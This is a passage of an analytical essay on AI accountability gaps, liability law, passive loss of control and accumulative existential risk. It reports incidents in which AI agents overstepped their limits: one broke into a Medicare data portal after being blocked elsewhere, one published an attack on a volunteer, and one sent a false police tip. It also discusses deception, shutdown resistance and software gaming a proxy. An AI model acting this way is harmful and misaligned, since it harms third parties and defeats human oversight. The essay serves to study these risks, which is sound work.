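- Nobody can trace the responsible party. In early 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. Its operator stayed anonymous and denied having ordered the attack or seen it before publication, as the blogger Jonas (2026) recounts in *The Accountability Gap*.
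- Everybody knows who is responsible, but that party faces no penalty that matters.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias set out the best-known version of the problem of foresight in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently. The maker of an ordinary machine has this control because they specified what it does. A learning machine keeps changing after it leaves the factory, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict its behaviour. In one of his examples, a lift that learns to schedule its own trips leaves an executive stuck on a high floor for half an hour, which costs him a lot of money. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

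Being unable to predict a particular act probably does not free someone from responsibility for it. A tiger's keeper cannot predict when it will bite but knows that tigers do, and English law makes the keeper liable without proof of carelessness. On this view, real responsibility gaps are rare, because someone nearly always chose to release a machine they knew to be unpredictable. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2021) also denies that learning machines create a gap, arguing that people's ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cover them.

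Lawmakers can also assign liability before anything goes wrong. International treaties on nuclear power make a plant's operator liable for an accident whoever was at fault, usually up to a fixed sum. Victims do not have to find out whether a technician or a valve manufacturer made the mistake. A similar rule for AI would deal well with unforeseeable harm from one company's product. It would be harder to apply to the flash crash, because hundreds of operators run trading programs in the same market.

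Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite error in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and its makers. The fatal Uber crash of 2018 is a partial example. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Vasquez was partly at fault, since investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. But Uber's engineers had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking, and the company had asked one person to watch a machine that rarely needed help, a task people do badly.

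Elish's argument weakens the case for the popular remedy of requiring a person to approve every decision an AI system makes. If that person defers to the system as readily as the inexperienced radiologists did in the mammography experiment, they will be formally accountable for its decisions but provide very little supervision.

### Commanders and their machines

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* raises the same problem for armies. Commanders can sometimes gain an advantage by ignoring the laws of war, for example by taking less care to spare civilians, and the threat of prosecution helps deter them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that automated weapons would weaken this deterrent because a commander could blame a violation on a malfunction.

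International criminal law holds commanders responsible for crimes by their forces that they should have known about and failed to prevent. But this rule requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one because it has no intent in the legal sense. A prosecutor would instead have to show that the commander's own decision to launch the autonomous weapon was criminal. That is feasible if the weapon plainly could not tell soldiers from civilians, but much harder if it had passed its tests and then failed. The loss of deterrence may be modest, since courts seldom try senior commanders anyway.

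*Hostile acts without intent*, by Cory Alpert for the Lowy Institute, describes a recent case from military intelligence. In September 2026 the US military believed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts of a nuclear weapon and prepared to intercept it. Officials then checked the intelligence and found that a chatbot had made it up. If the interception had gone ahead, the officers could have blamed the assessment and the analysts could have blamed the chatbot. Alpert compares the episode to Petrov's decision in 1983, and in both cases the safeguard was a person who doubted the warning.

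### Duty and standing

An accountability gap contributes to slow failure because nobody has a duty to stop a harmful process or the standing to make others stop it. A duty is an obligation to act, such as a regulator's obligation to inspect food. Standing is the right to bring a case, which courts usually grant only to people who can show they were harmed themselves.

Slow harm makes fault and causation hard to establish. Suppose that ten million people each lose $20 a year because companies use software that quietly raises prices. The total is $200 million, but nobody will spend $50,000 on a lawyer to recover $20. Many legal systems allow the victims to sue together, but they must still name a defendant who broke a rule. They cannot do that if hundreds of companies each made a small, lawful change, as the companies in the production web do. Each company can also truthfully say that stopping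 alone would achieve nothing.

Critch and Russell compare this to lead in food, which can slowly damage people's mental health even if nobody could detect it in any one meal. Regulators solved the problem by testing food and drugs and requiring shops to keep records, so they did not have to prove which meal had harmed whom. The comparison is encouraging, but scientists knew what lead does to the brain, whereas nobody has an equivalent test for whether one more automated decision is too many.

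Better accountability does not always help. In Christiano's slow story, police forces are accountable for the number of complaints, so they learn to suppress complaints. Making people answer for a proxy gives them a stronger reason to game it. Closing the accountability gap therefore has limited effect against slow failure, because a court or regulator must also be able to tell whether things are really getting better.

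### The Medicare breach

In the best-documented case of 2026, it is clear which company was responsible. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and turned to another. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI's review found no sign that it had read patients' records.

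OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, during a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. It waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff opened the email the next day, and the news took nine days in all to reach the prime minister's office. Australia learned who was responsible only because OpenAI reported itself. A less forthcoming developer, or an anonymous operator like MJ Rathbun's, might never have been traced.

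Matthias's argument fits the case poorly. OpenAI told reporters that its models had taken "actions we did not intend", but people can foresee a kind of behaviour without foreseeing the specific act. Dana McKay, a computing academic, objected that developers program these models to overcome obstacles, and the AI researcher Toby Walsh pointed out that OpenAI could have disconnected the computer from the internet (Information Age, *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, 2026). The former OpenAI board member Helen Toner had written in July that a similar intrusion, into Hugging Face, was "just a matter of time" (Toner 2026), but she wrote this after that intrusion, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

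The accountability gap was in criminal law. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said at first that an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). The lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age that the obvious offence, unauthorised access to restricted data, is a poor fit for AI agents. An agent is not a legal person and cannot have intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to prove that a person or company had them. That is very difficult when the agent does something its operator neither ordered nor foresaw.

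OpenAI apologised and set up an Australian task force (The Queenslander, 2026). It will not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from its review. One is for officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Australia already has an offence of this kind for foreign bribery. The new offence would avoid Hattie's problem, because a prosecutor would not need to show that anyone intended the harm.

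Albanese also promised a regulator with power to impose significant penalties, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, Bot Mutiny reported. Walsh doubts that fines can be large enough to matter to such wealthy companies and wants their leaders to be criminally liable. But heavier penalties could discourage companies from reporting themselves, and Australia found out about this case only through such a report. To address this, another recommendation is that officials explore legal protection for developers that disclose incidents and near misses.

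### A false tip and a set of lawsuits

In a similar incident in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The police marked the tip as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Pennsylvania punishes people who knowingly give the police false information, so the problem of intent arises again. In response, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, it announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). A developer can thus correct itself without a penalty, at least when the correction is easy and the publicity is bad.

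Lawsuits by American states do not depend on what a machine intended. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, following Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes assisted suicide. OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". Bot Mutiny reported that Texas has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer-protection and child-safety laws.

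These laws give attorneys general the standing that scattered victims often lack. The alleged wrong is the company's own marketing. If the states could also prove that OpenAI knew of the dangers, the case would be close to what Critch and Russell call wilful indifference. The courts have not ruled on the allegations.

The 2026 cases are evidence against the idea that AI generally leaves nobody to hold responsible. But they are not a fair sample, because cases with an unknown operator or hundreds of contributors are less likely to come to light or reach a court. The 2026 cases also concern particular acts and products, while slow failure consists of changes that may not break any rule.

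### Liability law

Courts have been unreceptive to the defence that an AI system was itself responsible for the harm. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger after its chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026 a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took proper care or that something else caused the damage.

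The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. Claimants would still have had to show that a developer or user was at fault, but courts could have presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output, and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The proposal was meant to address opacity, the problem that the auditors at X-corp cannot overcome. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, leaving the EU without common rules on fault in AI cases.

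The revised Product Liability Directive survived, and it applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Several of its rules answer particular gaps:

- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that they are likely.
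- If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.
- If the manufacturer is outside the European Union, the victim can turn to an importer or another company inside it.

A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence. Matthias's gap therefore remains in a narrow form. The directive also excludes free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, such as the scientists' algorithm in "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism".

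American courts have gone further in cases over DES, a drug given to pregnant women. Many companies had sold the same drug, and daughters who later developed cancer could not discover whose pills their mothers had taken. In 1980 the California Supreme Court allowed them to recover damages from each company according to its share of the market. This approach compensates victims who cannot identify which company harmed them, but it fits AI less well because companies' products differ.

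Suppose five companies with equal market shares sell AI systems, and each can save 5 by being careless, which causes 10 in damage to the public. If a court cannot tell which company caused the damage and divides the total by market share, a company that becomes careless saves 5 and pays only 2 of the 10 it adds. Each company has the same incentive, so all five become careless, and each then pays 10 to save 5. Making each company pay for its own damage would prevent this, but the court would need evidence of which company caused it.

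The European directive entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not for purely financial losses. If every employer in a town automated within a few years, and residents lost their wages and then their influence over the companies, they would have no claim under the directive because nobody had sold them a defective product.

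## Passive loss of control and accumulative risk

Most definitions of losing control of AI leave out cases where software replaces the workers of a whole town while doing exactly what its owners ask, because no system has escaped human control. Two ideas from 2024 and 2025 come closer to covering such cases. Passive loss of control happens when people stop exercising real oversight of AI decisions, even though no system is trying to escape it. Accumulative risk is existential risk that builds up from many smaller harms until it crosses a threshold.

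### Three international reports

After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 75 experts wrote the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). It describes loss of control as a future in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even if they are clearly doing harm. Most of the discussion concerns the agents themselves, such as whether mathematical results showing that many idealised agents would resist being switched off also apply to real ones.

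In one paragraph, the experts say that economic pressure may favour automation despite its drawbacks, and that people who rely too heavily on agents will find it harder to oversee them. They also worry about agents that make decisions in government, the armed forces and the courts. They do not name this pattern, and they treat it as making loss of control more likely rather than as a form of it. On their view, if every ministry handed its decisions to obedient software and stopped checking them, the risk of losing control would rise, but control would not yet be lost.

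The interim report also lists four "societal risk factors", conditions that make several AI risks more likely or more harmful:

- Developers may have little incentive to invest in safety. A leading model costs a great deal to develop and little to supply to one more customer, so being first with the best model can win most of the market.
- Regulation struggles to keep pace, and a new rule may be out of date by the time it takes effect.
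- Liability is hard to determine, because developers keep their data and methods secret and because data suppliers, developers and deployers all shape what a system does.
- Nobody can easily track how people train, deploy and use models. Carmakers and drug companies work under accepted safety standards that AI lacks.

OpenAI's late discovery of the Medicare breach supports the last factor. The list repeats much of what the 2023 surveys said about competition and accountability, but this is not independent confirmation, because Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote the Overview, belonged to the writing group, and Christiano and Russell were senior advisers. The four factors better explain why nobody would stop a harmful process than why people hand over decisions in the first place.

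The full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) calls this pattern passive loss of control. People delegate important decisions to AI systems that are so opaque, complex or fast that meaningful oversight is impossible or doesn't seem worth the effort. Or they trust the systems so much that they stop checking, and nobody requires them to check. The report bases this partly on research into automation bias, and adds that competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose to.

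People who cannot check a machine's work need a different remedy from people who can but don't. No trader could have reviewed every trade during the flash crash, so the only remedy was to slow automated trading. A radiologist can look at a mammogram again, so a rule or a better habit might be enough.

The section gives passive loss of control one paragraph, then turns to active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. Active loss requires systems that can undermine control and that do so, either because they are misaligned or because someone told them to. A few researchers favour handing over to superior machines, and the experts quote one founding figure of machine learning as saying that "we should not resist succession". Passive loss requires neither the ability to undermine control nor the behaviour. The experts agreed in January 2025 that existing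 systems could not yet undermine human control, but this does not rule out passive loss, for example in a ministry that has stopped reading what its software recommends.

Bengio and the other experts explain the imbalance by saying that researchers have mostly studied active, unintended loss of control. A survey of that research will have the same gaps. Developers can also test a model for deception before release, but they cannot test in a laboratory whether officials will still be checking its advice in five years.

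Passive loss of control also fits awkwardly with the report's general definition, which requires "no clear path to regaining control". A company that has stopped checking its software can start again unless it no longer employs anyone able to check, as the studies of deskilling suggest might happen, or cannot operate while someone checks. It meets the definition only in those two cases.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the second edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The headings under systemic risks fell from six to two, labour markets and the new "risks to human autonomy". The autonomy section covers early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, so the evidence behind passive loss of control now has its own section. Loss of control itself remains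 under malfunctions. Competition and weak regulation had already moved from the chapter on risks to the chapter on managing them in 2025.

This change gives the human side of the problem more room but splits the problem awkwardly. Autonomy mostly concerns what individuals can think and choose, so the category fits poorly when nobody really supervises a government department. If the department's software works as intended, the case is not a malfunction either. The writing group included Kasirzadeh as well as Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who both co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so unfamiliarity with the argument does not explain the change.

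### Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event ends humanity or permanently ruins its potential. Philosophers usually discuss this kind of catastrophe, as in Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paper clips, which gets rid of people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful atoms. Under the accumulative hypothesis, a long series of less severe disruptions wears down society's resilience until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover.

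She separates the two by how harm travels through the world:

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of harm | One superintelligent system sets off a rapid cascade | Local harms grow and combine over time |
| Reach of AI | Every critical infrastructure | Some critical systems but not others |
| Feedback | One way, towards the machine's goal | Between many AI systems and many institutions |

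Her illustration is a "perfect storm" in 2035. Propagandists use fake videos that nobody can distinguish from real ones. Criminals break into household devices and assemble them into networks that attack infrastructure. Governments, including democratic ones, watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Financial companies sell AI-designed products that few buyers understand, and trading algorithms make markets more volatile. Then a coordinated cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust official information resist efforts to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too busy at home to cooperate.

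These harms already exist in milder forms, which makes the accumulative scenario easier to connect to evidence than the paper-clip machine. But the scenario also requires several harms to worsen together for years without anyone fixing enough of them, and distant power grids to fail almost simultaneously. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis is less plausible than the decisive one. This is a fair reply to people who ignore the accumulative hypothesis, but it gives little indication of how probable either is.

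She answers two objections. One is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and that Covid-19 spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. The pandemic is mixed evidence. Almost every economy suffered and then recovered, and the same connections helped scientists develop vaccines within a year. These connections explain why a collapse might be worldwide, but an existential catastrophe must also be permanent, and her scenario gives less reason to expect that. Survivors of a long blackout and a war could rebuild, as others have, unless something about AI prevented them.

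The other objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity a strength because the world is complex, and she proposes computer simulations of how the harms interact. She may be right about the world, but her approach doesn't yet help a regulator decide which harm to deal with first.

### Thresholds and triggers

Accumulative risk differs from a sum of harms because it has a threshold. Suppose resilience is the size of the largest shock a society can survive, and it starts at 100. AI-related harms remove 3 points a year and repairs restore 1, so resilience falls by 2 a year. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance of a shock of size 60. Society survives every such shock for the first twenty years. From the twenty-first year, the next one is fatal, with a 65 per cent chance of occurring within ten years. If repairs restored 3 points a year, resilience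 would stay at 100 and society would survive every such shock.

The hypothesis therefore depends on whether harm outpaces repair. Kasirzadeh does not estimate either rate and leaves the threshold to later work, suggesting that people might set it using historical precedents, expert opinion and continuous monitoring. In a revised version of the paper, she names clear warning thresholds as an open problem.

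Banking offers the best-documented example of such a threshold. Kate Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, points out that no single powerful bank causes a financial crisis. Before the 2008 crisis, banks had spent decades reducing their cash reserves. A bank that ran short could borrow from others, so individual failures did no great damage and did not prompt stricter rules. Once reserves were low enough, a shock brought down many banks together.

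Some philosophers hope that a serious AI accident will frighten governments into acting in time. Vredenburgh thinks this hope is more reasonable for decisive risks. Where risk accumulates, the system absorbs accidents until it is close to failure, so people conclude from the early ones that it is safe. Central banks run stress tests to calculate whether a bank would survive a hypothetical shock, and she would like researchers to develop similar measures of how vulnerable societies are to AI. Researchers could then look for lost resilience directly, without waiting for an accident.

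Vredenburgh also explains why caution may never seem necessary. Under a rule against any decision that carries more than a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, 1,000 decisions to deploy AI, each with an independent risk of 0.01 per cent, would all be allowed, yet together they carry a risk of 9.5 per cent. The rule does not specify whether to judge the decisions singly or as a set, so somebody has to choose. Given how politicians have handled climate change, she doubts that they will judge the decisions as a set.

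A more basic objection is that the distinction itself may be unsound. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, holds that an existential catastrophe must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh's own definition includes a triggering event, which in her scenario is the attack on the power grids, so one could call the scenario a decisive catastrophe with a long build-up.

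To judge how accumulative a catastrophe is, it is best to ask what would happen without the trigger. In the numerical example, a society that prevented one fatal shock in the twenty-fifth year would gain about ten years on average before the next, and only restoring its resilience would make it safe. Preventing the paper-clip machine from starting would avert that catastrophe altogether. But somebody could still build another machine, so the difference is one of degree, and a catastrophe is more accumulative the less it matters which event set it off.

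The labels "accumulative" and "decisive" can describe different stages of the same process. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to the gradual build-up of nuclear weapons, which took decades, while Vredenburgh's example of a decisive risk is nuclear war, which could be over in hours. Kasirzadeh's definition also leaves out slow failures that never end in collapse, such as the one Russell describes, in which lotus eaters lose their independence without any blackout or war.

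### Who decides and how harm builds up

Bengio et al. (2025) mention the distinction between decisive and accumulative scenarios as related to their own. Passive loss of control and accumulative risk are easy to confuse because both contrast with a sudden machine takeover. The first concerns who makes decisions and the second concerns how harm builds up, so either can occur without the other.

| | Harm comes at once | Harm builds up |
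|---|---|---|
| **People still decide** | Leaders order a nuclear war | Fraudsters and propagandists use AI to wear down public trust |
| **People have stopped overseeing** | Automated retaliation responds to a false alarm | Governments depend on the treaty mediator in Critch and Russell's story |

Automated retaliation is a passive loss of control without a gradual build-up of harm. A single false alarm can do all the damage, even if society is as resilient that day as it was ten years earlier.

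Fraud and propaganda can add to accumulative risk without any loss of control. If criminals clone the voices of relatives and officials often enough, people could stop believing phone calls and ignore a genuine warning to leave their homes before a flood. AI makes the fraud cheap, but the criminals choose every target and keep full control of their tools. Better oversight by users would not help, because the users are committing the fraud. Much of Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario involves this kind of harm, so a rule that keeps a person in charge of every system would not prevent much of it.

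### New definitions of loss of control

By late 2025 the phrase "loss of control" had entered laws, company policies and diplomatic statements, and people used it in different senses. Charlotte Stix and her colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the definitions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found disagreement over whether AI must be more intelligent than people, whether the thing lost is control or only oversight, and whether people could get it back. They proposed three degrees instead:

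- Deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can stop it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues placed twelve scenarios from the literature on this scale, using economic impact as a stand-in for severity and persistence. That is sensible for accidents but would be misleading for slow failure, because delegation can make an economy grow while people lose their say in it. The early years of a production web, for example, would count as a success. The study explicitly excludes human disempowerment because it is uncertain.

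Another part of their argument nevertheless resembles accumulative risk. They expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI increasingly important roles and more access, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability". From then on, either a misaligned system or an ordinary malfunction could cause a loss of control, so solving alignment would remove only one of the two triggers. They advise limiting where people deploy a system, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. This would also slow passive loss of control, because the system would make fewer decisions. They conclude that society is very likely to face such a threat eventually, but they base this on a theoretical model and do not estimate the probability of any particular scenario.

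In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) begin by asking what control is, a question earlier writers had mostly skipped. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. For example, a farmer who controls his fields well but cannot cook stays hungry even after a great harvest. People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it, and Chin and colleagues argue that this has long been possible.

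On this account, staying in control requires four things: setting and resetting goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and subsystems whose goals fit together. The mechanisms of passive loss described in 2025 match failures of the second and third requirements. Opaque systems prevent people from sensing what is happening, fast ones act before people can intervene, and excessive trust removes the human decision from the loop. Complex systems exceed what overseers can handle.

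The definition is usefully more permissive than the 2025 one. Airline passengers do not oversee the autopilot, but they reliably get where they want to go, so they keep control of their journey. Delegation becomes a loss of control only when people stop getting what they want or can no longer change their goals. Some writers object that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it. Chin and colleagues treat control as a matter of degree that also depends on whose control is meant. In the automated town, the company's owners might keep control while the residents lose it.

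This definition of loss of control also covers a farmer ruined by drought and a government overthrown by an army. A regulator who had to report every such loss would need a narrower definition.

### Passive loss in law and company policy

Most policy frameworks cover only active loss of control. According to Stix and colleagues, a bill introduced in 2025 by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal lists ways a system could escape control, such as disobeying its instructions, changing its safety rules or resisting shutdown. Every item on the list involves the AI system doing something wrong. California's law on advanced AI, Senate Bill 53, treats loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, which excludes a gradual loss of human influence.

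The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering passive loss of control. It describes the risk as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could include a society too dependent on a model to switch it off. But the causes it lists, such as deception, resistance to goal changes and power-seeking, are again model behaviours.

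Companies focus on the same causes. Meta's 2026 policy includes the company's own ability to understand and oversee its systems, according to Chin and colleagues, while xAI measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy. One proposed set of seven warning signs includes scheming, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources, but not how often people check or overrule a system. Developers can monitor their models more easily than they can monitor their customers, so they are poorly placed to notice passive loss of control in other organisations.

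The rule that deals with it most directly is in a different part of European law, the EU's AI Act. Companies that sell high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, lending and policing, will have to design them so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to override the system and to recognise their own tendency to rely on it too much. This addresses the trust mechanism, although someone who can override a system may never do so. The rule also applies to each use separately. Software that picks a company's suppliers or sets its prices is generally not high-risk, so the rule would not apply even if every company in an industry had handed over those choices.

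## Causes, processes and outcomes listed as equals

The surveys list competition, automation, enfeeblement and diffusion of responsibility side by side, as if each were a separate danger. A single slow failure could involve all of them, some as causes, some as steps in the process and some as outcomes.

Lists of everyday AI harms have the same problem. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI systems, criticises catalogues that place "dataset bias" next to "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity". A team whose members are all alike may overlook a gap in its data, which may bias the system and lead to discrimination. An auditor should measure the discrimination, test for the bias and recommend changes to the team, but has to guess which items are causes, processes or outcomes if the list doesn't separate them.

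### Drivers, mechanisms and end states

The categories of slow failure fall into four kinds, and enfeeblement belongs to two of them.

| Category | Kind | Role in slow failure |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | Driver | Makes it costly to keep people in charge |
| Automation and delegation | Mechanism | Move work and decisions from people to machines |
| Enfeeblement | Mechanism and end state | Lost skill deepens dependence; in the extreme case, people can no longer govern themselves |
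| Diffusion of responsibility | Missing safeguard | Leaves nobody with a duty to stop the process |
| Permanent disempowerment | End state | People have lost their influence and any realistic way to regain it |

Competitive pressure puts organisations at a disadvantage if they keep people in charge of work that machines do faster, so they automate tasks and then delegate decisions. People who stop doing the work lose the skill, and newcomers never learn it, so fewer people can tell when a machine is wrong. Taking the work back becomes slower and more expensive, until nobody could do it in time. Diffusion of responsibility makes it less likely that anyone will interrupt this sequence, but it is not a step in it.

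Three feedback loops speed the process up:

- Lost skill makes it harder to take work back, so organisations delegate more and people lose more skill.
- Automated organisations deal with one another too fast for people to follow, which is a reason to automate the remaining human decisions.
- Each organisation that delegates puts more pressure on its rivals to do the same.

Once people lose skills by relying on AI and then rely on it more because they lack those skills, the loop no longer depends on competition. If people had already forgotten how to run a power grid, a treaty ending the AI race would not restore that skill.

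Enfeeblement is treated as both a mechanism and an outcome, partly because its definition shifted. Hendrycks and Mazeika listed it in 2022 among hazards and failure modes, which are ways for things to go wrong. A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues called it "an existential risk", which makes it an outcome. A doctor who has become worse at finding growths is an example of the mechanism, while a society that can no longer govern itself is an example of the outcome.

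### One ministry under five schemes

Suppose a ministry buys software from one company to decide disability benefit claims. The company trains it to make decisions that claimants do not overturn on appeal. At first, officials check every decision. The software makes fewer mistakes than they do, so the government cuts the budget for checking, and the ministry does not replace experienced officials who retire. After ten years, no official can tell whether a decision is right. By then the software has learned to refuse valid claims from people who rarely appeal.

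| Scheme | Where the ministry fits | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022 | Enfeeblement and proxy misspecification | Counts twice |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Parts of the AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs | No chapter covers the whole case |
| Critch and Russell, 2023 | Type 3, "worse than expected" | Ignores the ministry's own conduct |
| Slattery and colleagues, 2024 | Loss of human agency or governance failure | Coders must choose one |
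| Uuk and colleagues, 2024 | Overreliance and limited oversight as sources, governance as the risk | No order of events |

The 2023 Overview describes the ministry's loss of skill quite accurately, but it does so in the chapter on the AI race, and the ministry has no rival and delegated to save money. The failure to keep trained staff resembles the organisational risks, and the unfair refusals are a case of proxy gaming, which the Overview covers under rogue AIs.

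The case fits exactly one type in Critch and Russell's taxonomy, which makes counting easier. But their questions concern the people who created the technology, so the ministry's decision to stop checking doesn't affect the classification. The company expected its software to matter and did not expect harm, so the case is Type 3. It would be Type 4 if the company had known about the refusals and carried on. The case is not classed as Type 1, diffusion of responsibility, even though no official could justify a refusal to the person who received it.

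Uuk and colleagues come closest to a good description, but their lists don't show whether poor oversight leads to overreliance or the other way round.

### Adding up probabilities

Double counting matters most when risks are added into a total. Suppose people permanently lose their influence in 50 of 1,000 equally likely futures, a risk of 5 per cent. Mass delegation contributes to all 50, competition to 40, lost skill to 30 and diffuse responsibility to 20. An analyst who treated these four categories and the permanent loss of influence as five separate risks would count 190 futures and report a total risk of 19 per cent.

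Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest combining the risks from different hazards by weighting each risk by the probability of its hazard. This works for distinct hazards, such as a chemical leak and a car crash, but fails if one item on the list is a stage of another.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the total in a way that avoids the overlap. They distinguish existential outcomes that follow a civilisation-scale catastrophe from those that occur without one:

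P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + P(existential outcome without catastrophe)

Here *Q* is the probability that humanity avoids every kind of permanent loss after a catastrophe. The formula was given without numbers, so the figures below are only illustrative. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent and *Q* is 80 per cent, the first part is 2 per cent. The second part includes slow failure without any disaster. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that most institutions hand over their main decisions, a 40 per cent chance that they then lose the ability to check them, and a 15 per cent chance that they can then never recover that ability. Multiplying these gives 3 per cent. The total is therefore 5 per cent, but an analyst who considered only sudden catastrophes would report 2 per cent.

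Multiplication is correct there because each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. It would be wrong for end states that overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki name three such states: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. If humanity has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each one, multiplying gives a 73 per cent chance of avoiding all three. The true figure could be anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent, depending on how often they occur together.

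Expected losses are easier to add up than probabilities because they add correctly even when the dangers influence one another, provided no loss is counted twice. Adding the expected losses from both enfeeblement and disempowerment would count some losses twice, because people lose some of the same things in each.

### Research and remedies

In the 2022 risk equation, hazard, exposure and vulnerability raise risk, and the ability to cope lowers it. These terms help to separate the categories. In the ministry, the hazard is the flawed software. Delegation raises exposure because the software decides every claim. Lost skill raises vulnerability because nobody catches the errors, and it lowers the ability to cope because the ministry cannot go back to deciding by hand. Diffuse responsibility lowers the ability to cope further if no one has to put things right. Competitive pressure is not a term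 in the equation, but it can worsen all four terms at once. Permanent disempowerment is the outcome whose risk the equation describes.

As an illustration, if delegation doubles exposure, and lost skill doubles vulnerability and halves the ability to cope, the risk is eight times as high with the same software. The equation does not include time, so it cannot represent how delegation in one year reduces the ability to cope in the next.

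Hendrycks and Mazeika assign each field of safety research to part of the equation. Robustness lowers vulnerability, monitoring lowers exposure, and alignment lowers the hazard. Systemic safety, which includes work on cyberdefence and political decision-making, lowers all three. They assign no field to raising the ability to cope, the term that enfeeblement reduces most.

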